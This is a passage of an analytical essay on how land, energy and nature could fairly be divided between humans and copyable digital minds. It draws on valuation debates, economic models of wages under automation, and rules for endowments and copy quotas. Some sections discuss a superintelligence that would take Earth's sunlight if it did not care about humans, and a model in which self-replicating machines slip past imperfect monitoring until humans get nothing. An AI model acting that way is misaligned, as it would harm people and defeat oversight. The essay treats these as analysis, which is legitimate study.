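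Some philosophers reply that the advisers could rank the options if they knew more facts. John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness instead. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time doesn't become bald at any exact moment, and "better than" may have borderline cases too. In such a case, one option would be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but there would be no fact about which. Philosophers have offered many counterexamples to a principle Broome's argument depends on, so the dispute remains open.

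The dispute has limited bearing on how to divide resources. The argument is about one extra accelerator and leaves open whether a million extra would make the data centre better, so someone who accepts it could still give up the forest for enough compute. Incommensurability isn't a reason to keep the forest either. On one common view, a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, so if the two are incommensurable, the government may build the data centre.

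Repeated choices make this worse. The government could swap the forest for the data centre, then later swap the data centre for a slightly smaller forest that is neither better nor worse than the data centre. After enough rounds, it has lost most of the forest without making an unjustified trade. Broome answers that someone who has chosen should stick to the choice unless they now reject it. That is good advice for a person, but governments change every few years, and a digital mind could wait and offer each new one another trade.

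### Ranking without a unit

The philosopher Ruth Chang questions the assumption that better, worse and equal are the only possibilities when two things are compared. She thinks they can also be *on a par*, a fourth way of being comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity.

Chang's argument also applies to the forest. A series of forests, each slightly poorer than the last, could end with one dying tree. The data centre is clearly better than the tree, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. If she is right, every forest back up the series is also comparable with the data centre, including the old forest. Critics have attacked her claim about small changes, which looks a lot like the argument that removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap.

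If Chang is right, a society that finds the forest and the data centre on a par can commit itself to the forest, which gives it a reason to refuse later offers. This commitment is a better basis for protecting the forest than incomparability, but the society could equally have committed itself to the data centre.

Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) defend a similar position in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*. They favour *weak comparability*, in which values conflict but people can still choose reasonably by using their judgement, over *strong comparability*, in which a single standard ranks all the options. They reject energy as that standard as firmly as they reject money.

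The main example comes from Otto Neurath, a philosopher who took part in the 1920s debates about planned economies. Two factories make the same amount of the same product, but one uses 200 workers and 100 tonnes of coal, while the other uses 300 workers and 40 tonnes. Choosing between them means deciding whether 60 tonnes of coal are worth the labour of 100 people. Neurath thought this depended on whether people would get better at using solar heat and whether later generations might freeze, which can't be measured in units of coal or labour. The economist Ludwig von Mises replied that economic calculation was impossible without market prices. Von Mises had the better case for goods such as tractors, but the market price of coal doesn't reflect what people who aren't born yet would pay for it.

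Martinez-Alier and colleagues would put the options in the columns of a table, with a row for each criterion, such as species, landscape, income or carbon, and never add up the columns. A very bad score in one row can act as a veto. Usually no option is best in every row, and they want the choice made through an open process that includes ordinary citizens, not by a formula. This avoids the paradoxes of a single index, but it makes the result depend on who takes part and how fast they work. A process designed for a dispute about a dam may not work when some participants are digital minds that can read every document and draft a thousand objections overnight.

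### Objections to pricing itself

Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your husband or wife for a month. Raz thinks you would feel insulted because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion, not because companionship is worth more. In his view, a person who names a price has already given up part of being a companion. The U'wa people of Colombia took a similar position when they declared their land sacred to keep foreign oil companies out.

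The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson adds that comparing overall value often has no purpose. In her example, someone can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. They would normally ask what they owe their mother and their friend, rather than which of the two is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes do need the comparison. Dividing land between humans and digital minds seems to be one of those times, since fulfilling duties to both could easily require more land than is available.

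Michael Sandel argues in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that prices can corrupt the good they are attached to. In one of his examples, researchers asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site that the government was considering there, and 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added yearly compensation for each resident, support fell to 25 percent, because many people who would have accepted a civic duty didn't want to take a bribe. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise warns that a flawed economic case for conservation could undermine other good arguments for protecting nature. These are good reasons to be careful about announcing a price, but they don't show that it is wrong to work one out.

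### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people find it offensive, not just hard, to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country is worth in money. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, used 22 scenarios to separate taboo choices from those that are only difficult or confusing. The small-improvement argument is about difficult choices, where people hesitate, but someone who finds a trade repugnant may not hesitate at all.

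Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, Robert can pay a million dollars for a liver transplant that will save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on things like equipment and doctors' salaries. The psychologists call this a *taboo* trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money. In the other version, Robert has one liver and two dying boys. This is a *tragic* trade-off, between two sacred things. The story also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and what he chose. Participants then rated him, and the psychologists combined some of the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7:

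| What Robert does | Quick decision | Long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for thinking hard about a choice between two boys, but worse of him for thinking hard about a choice between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy.

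This outrage is probably some evidence that a trade is wrong, since people often notice a betrayal before they can explain it. But Johnny survives in both cells of the top row, and the outrage still more than doubles between them. Participants seem to have been judging what kind of person would need to think about the trade. That is a sensible way to judge a guardian, but it doesn't tell us whether the trade itself is bad. A million dollars of hospital equipment might also save several other children, which would make the trade-off tragic rather than taboo.

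The reaction also depends on politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from political groups about buying and selling things like votes, organs and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, while libertarians barely minded. Socialists were also more offended than the others by ordinary purchases, such as paying a cleaner. Because the groups disagree about which trades are offensive, they can't all be right.

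Clearing a forest for "more compute" sounds like spending Johnny's million on office equipment, while clearing it so that 100,000 minds can live sounds more like choosing between two patients. People's reaction to the trade will therefore depend heavily on whether they already believe that digital minds matter, so their reaction can't settle that question. Negotiators should still take outrage seriously, because people may abandon an agreement that disgusts them even if its terms are good.

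### Thirty-three trillion dollars a year

Ecologists and economists have tried to price the biosphere. In 1997, Robert Costanza, an ecological economist who studied embodied energy, and twelve co-authors valued the world's ecosystem services at about $33 trillion a year. Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water, flood protection and pollination. The estimate covered 17 services in 16 types of environment. It was a simple weighted index that multiplied the area of each type by a dollar value per hectare and added up the results.

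*The value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1998) lists tropical forest at $2,007 per hectare a year, or $3.8 trillion a year for all 1.9 billion hectares. Estuaries total slightly more, at $4.1 trillion a year, with less than a tenth of the area.

These figures can be converted directly into compute. Prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so a hectare of tropical forest would be worth about $4,400 a year today. An H100 rents for about $24,000 a year, so by this measure one chip is worth more than five hectares of rainforest. Cutting down five hectares of rainforest for one chip would be very odd, but nothing in the index rules it out.

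The numbers are also unstable. The original $33 trillion equals $46 trillion in 2007 dollars. *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) applied newer values per hectare to the same areas and got $145 trillion. Changes in land use since 1997 reduced this to $125 trillion. The biosphere's estimated value almost tripled while people were destroying parts of it. Estimates for a hectare of coral reef ranged from $36,794 to $2,129,122 a year, and even the lowest is about four times the 1997 figure after inflation. If a treaty had used this index to set shares, humans would have appeared far richer in 2011 than in 1997 only because the values per hectare had been revised.

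The economist Robert Ayres objected that the total couldn't exceed the world's gross national product, then about $25 trillion. Costanza and his co-authors answered that gross national product leaves out benefits nobody pays for, which seems right. They also mention an energy-based model that gave $34 trillion a year, close to their own total. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because someone had to convert the energy into dollars.

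A more serious problem is that prices for small changes can't measure the loss of the whole biosphere, without which everyone would die. Many writers credit Michael Toman's reply, *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998), with calling the total "a serious underestimate of infinity". Costanza and his co-authors accept that the biosphere's value is infinite in this sense, but point out that the same is true of agriculture, and national accounts still multiply the price of wheat by the harvest. This defends using the total to raise awareness, which they say was its purpose, but not using it to decide how much of the biosphere to give up.

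*Ecosystem services* (Farley, 2012) explains why even small trades can go wrong. The Amazon recycles about half of its rain, because trees return water to the air. If people clear enough of it, the rest may become too dry to survive. Each hectare could sell at a fair price until clearing one more pushes the whole forest past that point, and nobody may know beforehand which hectare it will be. Farley also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who noted that farming and forestry make up less than 3 percent of total output. Schelling concluded that if farm productivity fell by a third over fifty years, people would reach the income expected for 2050 one year late, but this measure leaves out the hunger that losing so much food could cause.

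In 2022, governments approved a *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* of nature's values by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity. According to ASEAN CHM's *IPBES Values Assessment*, the main findings are that decisions based on a narrow set of market values underpin the biodiversity crisis, and that more than 50 methods exist for making other values visible. One Nature Institute's *IPBES Assessment Report on the Diverse Values and Valuation of Nature* reports that only 2 percent of the more than 1,000 studies IPBES reviewed consulted stakeholders.

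### The price a refusal implies

The main objection to refusing to price the biosphere is that any decision about it implies a price. Suppose a company wants 100 hectares of forest for a data centre, and the next-best site, in a desert, would cost a million dollars more a year. If the government refuses permission, it treats each hectare of forest as worth at least $10,000 a year. If it also lets a farmer clear a similar forest for a profit of $500 a hectare, it could have saved more forest for less money. Costanza and his co-authors recommend using such implied prices to check whether decisions are consistent.

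This is a good objection to refusing to look at costs, but a much weaker one to refusing to trade. The $10,000 is a lower limit calculated after the decision, and the government never offered to sell at that price. Costanza and his co-authors themselves accept that people can act on their values without knowing the implied price. A refusal also doesn't have to be absolute, and it can take at least three practical forms.

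A treaty could protect a minimum amount of nature and allow trades above it. For example, it could require that at least 80 percent of the Amazon remain standing. The obvious things to protect are the parts of nature that people can't replace, which Farley calls "critical natural capital". But it is hard to know where the minimum lies. Passenger pigeons were once the most abundant birds on Earth, but they bred only in huge colonies, and they may have been doomed well before the last ones died. The minimum therefore needs a wide safety margin. People might also treat it as a target and sell everything above it.

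A stronger rule, strict priority, would put any amount of nature ahead of any amount of compute. The philosopher James Griffin calls this *trumping*. Taken literally, it would forbid running a trillion digital minds if this harmed one square metre of moss, and it would require putting everything into conservation before anything went to compute. Griffin also describes a milder version, in which *enough* of one good outranks any amount of another. Under that version, the moss has no special protection once enough nature is safe, so in practice it works much like a protected minimum.

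Negotiators could leave Earth out of the division and measure only what lies beyond it. They would then never need an exchange rate between forests and chips. Digital minds might complain that humans were getting a planet on top of their share of the rest, so it matters how much digital minds would give up by leaving Earth to humans.

### Earth's sunlight

One way to estimate that cost is to ask how much of the Sun's light Earth uses. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of radius R at a distance D. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πD², so Earth receives

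πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)²

With R = 6.4 million metres and D = 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, or less than one part in two billion. (Earth's share of the solar system's matter would be a different number.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this figure in a 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's wealth, which was about $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

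Trade wouldn't necessarily help. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky notes that this assumes both countries go on existing. A stronger party may gain more by taking the other's land than by buying what the other produces on it. Earth receives about 1.7×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. With 20 percent efficient panels, that sunlight could run about 27 trillion of the example digital minds at today's efficiency, or more than 3,000 for every living human. To keep their sunlight through trade alone, humans would have to produce something worth more than what those minds could produce with it.

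The LessWrong replies to *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* mostly concern whether a superintelligence might care about humans a little. Some commenters cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that it might, and that a little could be enough when sparing us would take so few resources. One suggests a better analogy, in which Arnault takes over your company when it makes $77 a year and builds it up to $170 billion a year, and you ask to keep the $77 as a pension. Another answers that caring a little may not be enough, since an AI that would pay one dollar for your survival will let you die if it costs two. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't rule out an AI that cares. It concludes only that the size of the solar system wouldn't lead an AI to spare Earth if the AI didn't care about us, and he is right about that.

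The small fraction matters more in a *fair* division than in Yudkowsky's argument, because the parties are supposed to give each other's interests some weight. Giving up less than a billionth of the sunlight to preserve the only known biosphere looks like an easy concession when measured as a percentage. It looks enormous to someone who counts lives, because 27 trillion minds would never run, and that number is the same however many more the rest of the Sun could support.

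Keeping people alive would also take far less sunlight than leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky puts a human body's power use at 100 watts, so everyone together needs 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of Earth's sunlight. Even the world's farmland and pasture receive only around 5 percent of that sunlight. Most of the sunlight set aside with Earth therefore falls on oceans, forests and deserts. The case for reserving that part has to rest on the value of nature itself or on people's attachment to it. The attachment is probably strong. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *On Eating the Sun*, expects that under any roughly democratic system, most people would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies.

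Leaving a gap for the sunlight might not be enough. Another commenter notes that the collectors would turn the light they caught into heat and give it off as infrared, so Earth could receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight. With the gap open, it would get both, roughly doubling the power it absorbs. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of that power, so doubling it would warm Earth by around 50 °C. A treaty that guaranteed Earth its usual amount of sunlight could therefore leave it uninhabitable, unless the treaty also limited Earth's temperature.

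All of this applies only once digital minds can live off Earth. Nearly all chips, power plants and chip factories are on Earth today, so setting the whole planet aside would leave almost nothing to divide. Until that changes, protecting a minimum amount of land is more realistic, and the rest still needs an exchange rate.

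## Whether prices remain fair when digital minds can be copied and land cannot

A market with equal budgets looked fair when one human traded with one digital mind. But a digital mind with access to spare hardware could copy itself within minutes, while the amount of land would stay almost the same.

Suppose ten humans and N digital minds rent land in the same market. There are 100 units of land, and every mind has a budget of 1 a year. Humans spend half their budget on land. Digital minds spend a tenth, mostly on room for their power supply. Total spending on land is 5 + 0.1N, so a unit rents for (5 + 0.1N)/100, and

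land per human = 0.5 / rent = 50 / (5 + 0.1N)

| Digital minds | Rent of a unit | Land per human | Land per digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 | none |
| 50 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 |
| 950 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Humans end up with 95 percent less land, although nobody took any from them. The division is still envy-free because all the budgets are equal. If a person needs one unit of land to grow enough food, people go hungry once there are more than 450 digital minds. Spending their whole budget on land delays this only until there are 900.

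Economists don't usually count a higher price as an injury, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. That is a good reply if the humans are the sellers. Suppose each human owns 10 units of land from the start, and everyone also earns 1 a year by working. With 950 digital minds, a unit rents for 2 a year, so each human has an income of 21. Each human chooses to keep 5.25 units and rent out the rest, which leaves about ten times as much to spend on other things as before the digital minds arrived. Since the humans could have kept all their land and chose not to, the digital minds have made them better off.

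The rent measures the scarcity of land correctly in both cases. The humans in the original market are worse off because every new copy arrives with a full budget.

### Wages and the upkeep of a copied mind

Most budgets come from work, so it matters what copying does to wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models an economy in which machines at first do only a few jobs. They make the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise with output. Once machines can replace workers outright, investors keep building them until a machine's earnings only just repay its cost:

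wage = (interest rate + rate at which machine prices fall) × price of a machine

Suppose a machine that can replace a worker costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10 percent, and machine prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. The machine has to earn about $45,000 a year to cover interest and its loss of value, and a human who does the same work gets the same wage. Two years later, the price of a new machine and the wage have both halved. The wage could fall below what a person needs to live on.

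Hanson argues that human incomes could rise rapidly if humans kept a constant share of the capital, because with his numbers the world economy grows by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3. Wages could also keep rising if people insisted on a real human for some services. *What the Future Holds* summarizes his view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought population growth would make people richer, while Thomas Malthus expected it to keep most of them close to starvation.

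### What happens when land is scarce

The economist Anton Korinek puts humans and machines on the same footing. In Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, both absorb resources, supply work, and grow in number when they get more than their upkeep. His simplest example has one product and a fixed input T, such as land:

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

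Y is output, Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. In a competitive market, landowners receive a fraction α of output.

Set T and both productivities to 1, and let α be one half. Suppose a human needs 0.1 units of output to survive, but a machine needs only 0.01. A hundred humans on their own produce √100 = 10 units, which is just enough. Half of that is wages and half is rent. Now let machines copy themselves until they earn only their upkeep, which happens when humans and machines together number 2,500. If the human population stays at 100, the result is:

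| | Humans only | 100 humans and 2,400 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 50 |
| Wage per worker | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total human wages | 5 | 1 |
| Land rent | 5 | 25 |
| Human income if humans own the land | 10 | 26 |
| Human income if machines own the land | not applicable | 1 |

The outcome depends on who owns the land. If humans own it, they have 2.6 times as much as before, and their number could grow to about 278. If machines own it, humans earn a tenth of what they need and die out, while the rent lets the machines multiply to 10,000. Korinek adds that such an economy could run without humans to buy its products.

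In the general version of Korinek's model, human numbers and wages shrink towards zero as machines become ever more productive, unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep all the rents, which he describes as machines having no property rights. The second is that the fixed inputs humans live on are worthless to machines. The third is that machines depend on a product that cannot be made without human labour. Relying on the third condition would be risky, because better software could remove the need for that labour.

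Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall, but admits that this argument fails when inputs like land are scarce. In the example above, total wages fall by 80 percent. He adds in a footnote that wages and land rents *together* would still rise, as they do here, from 10 to 26. The footnote also says that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may be true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would see their income fall from 0.05 to 0.01.

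How much wages fall depends heavily on α, the share of output that goes to landowners. In the example, landowners get half of output, so a 25-fold increase in workers cuts the wage by 80 percent. If they got 5 percent, the same increase would cut it by 15 percent, and even a millionfold increase would only halve it. The economist Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that crowding looks weak today because natural resources receive a small share of output. He limits this claim to conditions not too far from the present, which excludes a world with a million times as many workers.

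Wages can also fall when land is plentiful. In one of Trammell's examples, capital can either equip human workers or produce things without them. If production without workers improves much faster, investors move their money there, and workers are left with fewer tools. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. So falling wages alone wouldn't show that digital minds were crowding humans off the land.

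### Machines that favour their own copies

All of these models assume that prices steer production well. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how this assumption can fail when machines make machines. Their economy has a fixed supply of electricity, and each machine's software divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for humans. In the efficient arrangement, every machine makes one replacement for itself, and the rest of its output goes to humans.

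Now suppose an error in the code creates a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement for itself. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, the faulty machine sells at a low price, firms use it less, and it disappears. If they can judge it only by noisy signs of its performance, they will sometimes pay full price. Halving the fault roughly halves how much faster the machine spreads but cuts the market penalty to about a quarter. A small enough fault therefore always spreads. Unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and humans consume nothing.

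Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets are efficient. It is a good warning against trusting prices alone, but it depends heavily on the assumption about errors. Engineers can check whether a digital copy is identical to the original without understanding how either works. This check would catch accidental changes, but it wouldn't help if each generation of AI trained a different successor.

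Ely and Szentes also count only human consumption as a benefit. If the machines were minds with interests, an economy that produced only machines might be terrible for humans and still be efficient, because helping the humans would make the machines worse off. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) looks for conditions under which markets stay efficient when the interests of some artificial systems count. These conditions include institutions that verify which systems count. Even if the conditions hold, the market could leave people with nothing.

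### Stipends for a growing population

A basic income would give everyone a budget that didn't depend on wages. Suppose governments paid out $8 trillion a year, or $1,000 for each of 8 billion people. If 140 billion digital minds also qualified, everyone would get $54, which would buy only a year's wheat at the price used earlier. A population of one million digital minds that doubled every year would pass 140 billion in about 17 years. Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable", since every increase in the fund could support more copies.

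The government could instead spend each dollar where it bought the most years of life. At today's prices, this would favour humans over the example digital mind, which costs $24,000 a year to run, enough to buy a year's wheat for 444 people. If running costs fell in line with a 40 percent yearly gain in chip efficiency, the digital mind would become cheaper to run than a human is to feed after about 18 years. If a mind could run on only as much computation as Llama-2 7B, it would already be cheaper, at about $34 a year, and nearly all the money would go to minds of that size.

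### Taxing rents

Land is an unusually good thing to tax because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of it. Taxing energy needs more care, because a tax on the value of sunny sites or waterfalls wouldn't reduce their number, but a tax on solar panels would mean fewer panels.

After collecting the rent, the government has to decide who receives it. In the market with ten humans, suppose every mind earns 1 by working, and the government taxes away all the land rent and pays it out again. Suppose too that all the digital minds descend from ten originals, so there are ten *lineages*.

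| Who receives the rent | Land per human with 50 digital minds | Land per human with 950 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind equally | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ten humans and ten lineages equally | 6 | 2.9 |
| Humans only | 7.5 | 5.25 |

Paying every mind equally does not help humans afford land, because all budgets rise by the same proportion and so do rents. A land tax therefore protects humans only if it comes with a better rule than equal budgets for how much each new copy can claim.

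Paying only humans gives the same result as letting them own the land. This protects humans best, but digital minds could fairly object to getting nothing from land that neither they nor humans made. Shulman and Bostrom warn against defending human privileges with arguments once used to justify oppressing other humans, but they also think a compromise that preserves human property could be defensible. In this example, the compromise would at least have the clear purpose of guaranteeing each human 5 units or more, however many digital minds there are.

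### Endowments for each lineage

A lineage endowment gives one share to each original mind, which has to divide it with its copies. If copies had no other income, ten digital lineages with a budget of 1 each would leave every human 8.3 units of land, whether the lineages contained ten minds in total or ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where someone who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies.

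Humans already live with a version of this rule, because children divide what their parents leave. If a human population stays the same size, the inheritance per person stays the same. The rule would restrict digital minds more than humans only because digital minds can multiply much faster.

An endowment keeps copies from claiming more of the initial shares, but it doesn't limit what they can buy with their earnings. In the table above, the ten lineages receive a fixed half of the rent, yet the land per human still falls from 6 units to 2.9 as the copies bring in more wages.

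Lineages also have to be identifiable, because a developer could train a thousand slightly different minds and ask for an endowment for each. The simplest defence would be to recognise only lineages that existed on a certain date. A mind created later without an original to inherit from would then have no endowment, so the agreement would need to make its creator responsible for supporting it.

### Limits on copying

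Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would restrict the practice, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to put up enough money for the child's needs. They argue that if we would accept such a rule for humans, a similar rule for digital minds may be acceptable too.

Many companies could afford a bond for the example digital mind. If its upkeep starts at $24,000 a year and each later year costs 1/1.4 as much as the one before, an unlimited life costs $84,000 in total, even if the bond earns no interest. The bond would protect the copy from being switched off for lack of money. But it wouldn't protect humans from higher rents, because a mind with a bond still uses land and energy.

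In the original market, a quota of 50 digital minds would keep each human's land at 5 units. The quota would also have to cover speed, because one mind running 950 times as fast could use about as much power as 950 copies and might earn as much too. A limit on the total land and energy that digital minds use would cover both number and speed, and would let them choose between more minds and faster ones.

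In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) proposes a "human reservation" that would give humans restricted property rights over scarce inputs. The restriction could be a ban on selling, which would matter because machines may be more patient than people, and a patient buyer can wait for each generation of owners to need cash. Tenants would still need other support, such as the subsistence income Korinek also suggests.

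Such an income would need its own price index. Korinek points out that the goods machines use get cheaper faster than the goods humans use. If human living costs rose by 5 percent while those of digital minds fell by 30 percent, an index that weighted them equally would fall by 12.5 percent, and a stipend tied to it would shrink even though people needed more.

### How far land and energy can expand

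The most useful thing to measure is how much new land and energy people could bring into use as digital minds multiply. In the market at the start of this section, humans would have kept all 10 units of their land despite the copying if each new digital mind had added 2 units to the supply.

The example mind needs about 40 square metres of solar panels, so panels covering the Sahara could power more than 200 billion such minds without using any farmland. If the number of minds doubled every year from one million, the desert would be full in about 18 years, or about 34 years if chips also became 40 percent more efficient each year. Expansion could delay the conflict for decades, and energy from space could delay it much longer, but steady doubling would eventually use up any fixed area.

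Korinek's second condition also suggests measuring how much the needs of humans and digital minds overlap. A data centre in the Sahara doesn't use land that could grow wheat, but it may still compete with farmers for copper, water or shipping. If only one side wants an input, it can have any price without harming the other side.

The share of income that goes to owners of land and energy would show how serious the competition had become. If production can easily use less land per machine, that share may stay small as machines multiply, and Trammell's observation about today's economy would still apply. If each machine needs a nearly fixed amount of land or energy, the share will rise steeply as those inputs run short, and wages will fall.

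Farm rents would be a simple local check. If there were a hundred times as many digital minds and American cropland still rented for about $400 a hectare, after inflation, the minds would probably be using resources that farmers didn't want. But rents would rise only after the minds that caused the increase existed. Refusing to make a copy is much easier to justify than switching one off, so a limit based on rents would have to take effect well before people were short of land.

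## Whether a share should count stocks or flows, and when it is used

A digital mind that finds land or energy too expensive this year can pause until they get cheaper. Humans can't, because their bodies constantly need food and warmth. A party that can wait can save its yearly allowance, and savings can grow, so two shares that are equal today may be very unequal later.

### Equal stocks and equal flows

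Suppose a human and a digital mind divide 200 units of capital, such as solar farms. Capital earns 5 percent a year, because its owners can use some of the output to build more. A stock S at an interest rate r then provides a yearly flow of

F = r × S

forever, without shrinking. So 100 units of capital provide 5 units a year, and a promise of 5 units a year forever is worth 100 units today.

The human needs an income straight away. The digital mind pauses for 50 years, during which its capital grows by a factor of 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5. Equal stocks and equal flows lead to very different divisions:

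| Rule | Human's capital today | Digital mind's capital today | Human's yearly income from the start | Digital mind's yearly income after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stocks | 100 | 100 | 5 | 57 |
| Equal flows | 184 | 16 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

If the rule is equal flows, the digital mind needs only 16 units today, because they grow to 184 by the time it wakes. At 1 percent interest, the same rule would give the human 124 units and the digital mind 76, so the parties would also have to agree on an interest rate forecast.

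A human who needs all 5 units a year can save only by going hungry, which weakens the argument for equal stocks that the human was free to save too. Economists often describe interest as a reward for putting off consumption. A paused mind puts it off without noticing, so on this view its claim to 57 units a year looks weak. The claim is stronger if interest is payment for the use of capital, since the mind could have lent out its solar farms for those 50 years.

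Peter Thellusson, a merchant who died in 1797, left most of his estate to gather interest, unspent, for the lifetimes of his sons and grandsons. Many people feared that the fund would become enormous, and in 1800 the British Parliament limited how long such trusts could accumulate, often to 21 years. With a 21-year limit, the digital mind's 100 units would stop growing at 279, and its income after the pause would be 14 units a year instead of 57.

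Being able to pause also helps a digital mind in negotiations. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to split something until one of them accepts. If each round of delay makes the prize worth 10 percent less to the human but only 1 percent less to the digital mind, the digital mind gets about 91 percent, even when the human makes the first offer. If delay doesn't lower the prize's value to the digital mind at all, it gets everything. A guaranteed food supply would improve the human's share of other things too, because someone who isn't hungry can turn down a bad offer.

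### The aestivation argument

Stored energy does not grow, but it might power more computation if it is used later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) make this argument in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe. They suggest that advanced civilisations may be *aestivating*, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season.

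Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, so a computer can do more with a joule in colder surroundings. This is true even of a reversible computer, which still has to erase bits to correct errors. Apart from some large black holes, the coldest place to put the heat is the cosmic background radiation left over from the early universe, which is now at 2.7 K and cools as space expands. Because the expansion is accelerating, space has a horizon that gives off faint radiation, and this sets a minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues expect the cooling to end there, at about 2.67×10⁻³⁰ K, some 1.4 trillion years from now.

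| Where the heat goes | Temperature | Energy to erase one bit | Bits per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air on Earth | 300 K | 2.9×10⁻²¹ J | 3.5×10²⁰ |
| Cosmic background today | 2.7 K | 2.6×10⁻²³ J | 3.9×10²² |
| Cosmic background at its coldest | 2.67×10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6×10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9×10⁵² |

Even now, releasing heat into space instead of air would let a joule power 111 times as much computation. Waiting until space is as cold as it will get would multiply that by another 10³⁰. If the argument is right, the mass of the Earth, converted into energy at that point, could power more computation than the observable universe could today.

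The real gain would probably be much smaller, for reasons given in the paper. A working computer warms itself, so it has to run extremely slowly to stay near the background temperature. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. In another example, the civilisation has to use up its matter within 10³³ years, before its protons decay, and its own heat keeps it at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. Waiting then lets it do about 350,000 times as much computation as it could by using the energy at today's background temperature.

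Cooling is also a very slow investment. A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years works out to about five billionths of a percent a year, so a stored joule takes 14 billion years to double in value. Capital growing at 5 percent a year would gain as much in about 1,400 years, if there were enough matter to sustain that growth. Marginal Revolution's *Are the aliens merely sleeping?* (2017) connects aestivation with economist Knut Wicksell's parable about wine, whose owner should keep aging it only while it gains value faster than other investments would. By that test, storing energy for a colder universe makes sense only after economic growth has practically stopped.

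Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to be patient, because they will have dealt with most threats to their survival and have little left to learn from the present universe. They add that a mind may judge a wait by how long it feels, and a pause feels like no time. This is a good answer to impatience, but a mind that feels no delay can still lose out by storing energy it could have invested.

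### Counting bits instead of joules

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) criticised the argument's thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Charles Bennett is the physicist who worked out how to compute reversibly, and Robin Hanson is the economist who modelled wages in an economy of machines. They point out that kT ln 2 is the energy needed to move a bit's entropy into surroundings at temperature T, and that a civilisation doesn't have to use the cosmic background for this. Any system below its maximum entropy can absorb some, and today's universe has vast numbers of such systems.

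A blank memory is the simplest example. A computer can swap a faulty bit for a zero from the memory, which then has one zero fewer. In principle the swap takes no energy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any date, regardless of the temperature of the universe.

More generally, a system with entropy S, whose entropy could rise to S_max without any change in its energy, can absorb

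N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

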